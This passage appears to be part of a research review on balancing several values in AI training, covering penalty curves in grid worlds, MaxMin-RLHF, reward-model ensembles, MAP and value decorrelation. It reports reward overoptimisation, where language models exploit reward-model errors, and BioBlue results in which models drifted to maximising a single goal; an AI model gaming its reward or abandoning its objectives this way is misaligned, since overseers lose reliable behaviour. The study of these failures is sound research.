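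| World | Linear sum | Exp-log curve | Threshold rule | Linear sum, damage × 100 | Squared loss, damage × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Doors | −0.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Sokoban | −15.0 | −10.3 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.8 | 28.0 | 27.1 | 27.4 | 27.6 |

The last two columns are close in every world, as the threshold formula c/(c + L) predicts. Multiplying the damage by 10 and then squaring it turns a loss of one unit into 100, the same as multiplying it by 100 in a linear sum.

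The exp-log curve protects bottles and doors with a much smaller penalty, because a loss of one unit counts as only 1.7. Smith and colleagues attribute this protection mainly to the logarithm, which gives performance strongly diminishing returns. When they multiplied the performance reward by 100, the curve still scored 6.4 in BreakableBottles, against 1.4 for the linear sum. Taking the logarithm turns the factor of 100 into an addition of about 4.6 to every large gain, so the difference between two large gains hardly changes.

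Shrinking the alignment reward to a hundredth of its size removed the protection. The exp-log curve then scored 1.4 in BreakableBottles and −15.0 in Sokoban, no better than the linear sum. At a tenth of the usual size, the results were mixed. The curve had its best score in Doors, 8.3, but scored only 1.9 in BreakableBottles. The factor of 0.01 is applied before the curve, so a loss of 0.01 falls on a part of the exponential that is almost straight. Multiplying the curve's output by a weight instead would have kept the curve steep. The experiments did not try this, so they only partly test whether a steep loss can protect a lightly weighted value.

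Making the curve too steep also hurt performance. When the alignment reward was 100 times its usual size, the curve turned a loss of one unit into a loss of about 10⁴³. The agent's score in BreakableBottles fell to −3.5, while the linear sum scored 6.1.

These scores were measured during learning. After training, the best of the new rules did about as well as the threshold rule, so the advantage was mostly in making fewer mistakes while learning. A smooth penalty helps prevent these mistakes because it responds to risk. An estimated 10% chance of losing one unit counts as a loss of 0.1, which becomes zero if the agent rounds to whole units. When Smith and colleagues rounded the alignment estimates to whole units, the curve's score in BreakableBottles fell from about 6.5 to 4.1. The curve also lost its advantage there when they applied it to each separate reward instead of to the estimated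 total.

The Sokoban result shows that such comparisons can be fragile. In an earlier version of the work, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, the exp-log curve scored 11.1, slightly better than the threshold rule. In the later version, which averages 100 repetitions, the exp-log curve scored −10.3 and the threshold rule scored 10.8.

Smith and colleagues also warn that an agent with steep penalties and dozens of objectives may do nothing, because almost any action will hurt at least one objective. Two objectives are too few to reveal this problem. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help whenever the curve rules out an option that the agent would have chosen under a linear sum and no other workable plan remains.

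### Minorities in a single reward model

The problem of small weights takes a different form in language models, because their training data come from people who disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

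*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this process can lose a minority's preferences. In the paper's first experiment, 80% of the comparisons favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned to write very positive reviews but not short ones.

They then used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and had GPT-4 simulate people in two groups with different tastes. The first two columns of figures below show how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. The last two show how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. These win rates are averaged over three pairs of groups.

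| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups equal | 67% | 70% | 55% | 53% |
| One reward model, 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% | 56% | 48% |
| One reward model, 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 57% | 57% |

Most of the drop in the reward model's accuracy for the minority happens as the ratio of group sizes goes from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1. When the minority is a third of the people, the model is already slightly less accurate for them than guessing would be. This looks much like the one-half threshold for linear objectives, and the way people give feedback helps explain it. When two groups disagree about a pair of responses, a single reward model can rank the pair in only one order, and it learns the order that most of the comparisons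 support.

A steep loss cannot fully correct this, because a comparison doesn't record how bad a response would be. Suppose two thirds of people mildly prefer a response and choose it 80% of the time, while the other third find it unbearable and always reject it. The response still wins 53% of its comparisons. Strong feelings make people's choices more consistent, but someone who always rejects a response cannot also show that it is a hundred times worse.

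As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group. Their algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains the reward models and repeats. It then trains the language model, using at each step the reward of the group that is currently worst off. As with Armstrong's expected minimum, a group's size no longer affects how much protection it gets.

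This raised the minority's average win rate to 57%, from 45% with a single reward model at 10 to 1, with no apparent harm to the majority. So these groups' tastes were compatible enough for one model to satisfy both. The evidence is modest because each test used 50 prompts, which gives a single win rate a standard error of about seven percentage points, although all three pairs of groups show the same pattern. The algorithm sorted everyone correctly after four rounds, but the two groups in that test were the same size, so the test doesn't show that the algorithm would find a small, unlabelled minority.

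### The lowest of several estimates

Researchers have also used a minimum to deal with errors in the reward model. If a language model optimises an imperfect reward model for long enough, the predicted reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training several reward models to estimate the same reward and combining their estimates in one of three ways: taking the mean, taking the lowest, or taking the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among them.

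Suppose three reward models each score an honest answer at 0.5, and score a misleading answer at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The misleading answer has the higher mean, 0.6, but the honest answer wins if each is judged by its lowest score. Subtracting the variance of the three scores from the mean lowers the misleading answer to 0.47, so it loses, but subtracting only half the variance leaves it at 0.54, so it wins. When the lowest score is used, one low score can rule out a response, so the language model can't exploit an error unless all the reward models overrate the same response.

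*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises experiments in which cautious rules of this kind substantially reduced overoptimisation, particularly when some preference labels were wrong. Reward models with separate pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) worked better together than those that differed only in the later, shorter stage. They still did not eliminate overoptimisation, because all of them shared some failures. Armstrong's minimum has the same limit when a value is missing from his list.

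Disagreement among reward models may also be a poor way to choose what to ask people. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 finding by Gleave and Irving that choosing new comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. This is some evidence against the hope that an agent can use its uncertainty to decide when to check with people.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the worst-case rule to Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Each trained model's probabilities for its responses imply a reward, and the algorithm uses the lowest of these rewards.

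### Minimum levels instead of weights

Developers can set a minimum level for each value instead of choosing a weight and hoping it is large enough. In *MAP*, the Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette (Wang, Le and colleagues, 2025), a user sets a minimum average score for each value. The method then searches for the model that meets all the minimums while staying as close as possible to the original model.

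The solution multiplies the original probability of each response by

exp(λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λₘrₘ),

where r₁ to rₘ are the response's scores on the m values and the multipliers λ are zero or more. The multipliers act as weights, but the algorithm calculates them from the minimums. If the other changes already keep a value above its minimum, its multiplier is zero. Unlike an omission in an ordinary weighted sum, that is safe as long as the minimum holds.

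Wang and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can reach every combination of average scores that any other reward function could reach under this kind of training. This holds despite the all-or-nothing behaviour of linear objectives because training also penalises drift from the original model. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two responses, one scoring 1 on A and the other scoring 1 on B. With multipliers of 1 for A and 2 for B, A's response keeps a probability of 27%. Making both multipliers ten times as large cuts that to about 0.005%. The drift penalty therefore protects a lightly weighted value less as optimisation gets stronger.

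Wang and colleagues tried to improve a small language model, OPT-1.3B, on humour, helpfulness and harmlessness without making it worse on diversity, coherence or perplexity (a measure of how predictable the text is). They set the minimum score for each of the first three at the 70th percentile of the original model's scores. One version of their method draws several responses from the original model and uses the multipliers to pick among them. The other fine-tunes the model's parameters. The table also includes a version that selects responses for helpfulness alone.

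| Version | Humour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.07 | −1.47 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Helpfulness alone, by selection | 1.99 | −0.75 | −0.35 | 0.43 |
| All six minimums, by selection | 2.49 | −1.29 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| All six minimums, by fine-tuning | 2.17 | −2.28 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Improving helpfulness alone made the responses more harmful. Selection with all six minimums improved the three main values together and preserved coherence, although coherence had a multiplier of only 0.02 and humour had one of 12.77. The scores have different scales, so the multipliers do not measure importance. Fine-tuning with the same multipliers made the model less helpful than the original and much less coherent. The multipliers are correct for an ideal model that can produce any distribution of responses, and the fine-tuned model was too far from that ideal.

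A minimum also has to be achievable. According to the algorithm, OPT-1.3B could not reach the 80th percentile on all three main values at once, but a larger model, Llama2-7B-chat, could. When the minimums are out of reach, the algorithm can move all of them back towards the original model's levels, or satisfy them in the user's order of priority, which again requires the user to decide which values matter most.

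People also need to know where to set a minimum. The 70th percentile of a model's own scores has no particular connection with the point where a loss becomes severe. And because MAP's minimums apply to averages, they permit rare disasters. A model that scores 1 on 99% of its responses and −49 on the rest averages 0.5, so it meets a minimum of 0.5. A steep loss applied to each response would count the disasters more heavily.

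### Less interference between values

A small weight is also more likely to be enough to protect a value if doing so sacrifices less of the others. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce that sacrifice in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*. They start from a method that trains a separate copy of a language model for each value, records how each copy's parameters changed, and adds the changes together. These changes often interfere with each other, so adding those for helpfulness makes the model less harmless.

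Xu and colleagues train the copies one after another and penalise statistical dependence between each new set of changes and the earlier ones. They then try many combinations, multiplying each set of changes by a number between 0 and 1. Unlike the usual method, theirs doesn't require these numbers to sum to 1, so a model can receive both sets of changes at full strength. They keep the combinations that no other combination beats on every value.

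With LLaMA2-7B as the base model, the two steps had the following effects:

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Added changes, neither step | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Wider range of combinations only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Less dependence only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both steps | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Reducing dependence accounted for most of the effect and improved both values. In terms of the threshold c/(c + L), it lowers c, the gain available from abandoning a value, without changing the weight or making the loss steeper. It can't help where two values truly conflict, such as when a user asks for instructions that are useful only for doing harm.

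### When a model departs from its objective

All these experiments use a few objectives that the researchers had already identified and could measure. The grid worlds have two, MAP has up to six, and Xu and colleagues mostly use two but add honesty in a further test. Because Wang and colleagues also measured harmlessness, they could see that optimising for helpfulness alone made responses more harmful. If an objective left out a value that nobody had thought to measure, experiments like these would not reveal the loss.

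Even for the values they list, these experiments rely on proxies. Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both measured helpfulness and harmlessness with small reward models based on GPT-2. Wang and colleagues also optimised the scores they reported, so a rise in harmlessness may partly reflect scoring errors. In one of their samples, a user asks how to monitor a spouse's whereabouts, and the version trained to reach the 80th percentile for harmlessness recommends a location feature in an app. Xu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training on human comparisons and using GPT-4 as a second evaluator. GPT-4's evaluations favoured their method on most measures.

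The argument about steep losses applies to an agent that maximises its objective, whereas training only selects for behaviour that scored well during training. The fine-tuned OPT-1.3B had the right multipliers and still became less helpful. More capable models may follow their training objectives more closely or find more ways to depart from them, and none of these experiments can show which.

Pihlakas has since tested language models on objectives that are themselves balanced. In *BioBlue* (2025), the models had to keep quantities near a target, or balance several goals with diminishing returns, over many steps. After each step they received a written report of their rewards, which fell if they overshot a target or shrank as they pursued one goal further. Many runs began well, but the models' behaviour gradually shifted towards maximising a single quantity without limit. The shape of the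 rewards should have protected every goal, but the models stopped acting on it. They usually didn't recover, and a test that ended before the shift would have missed the failure.
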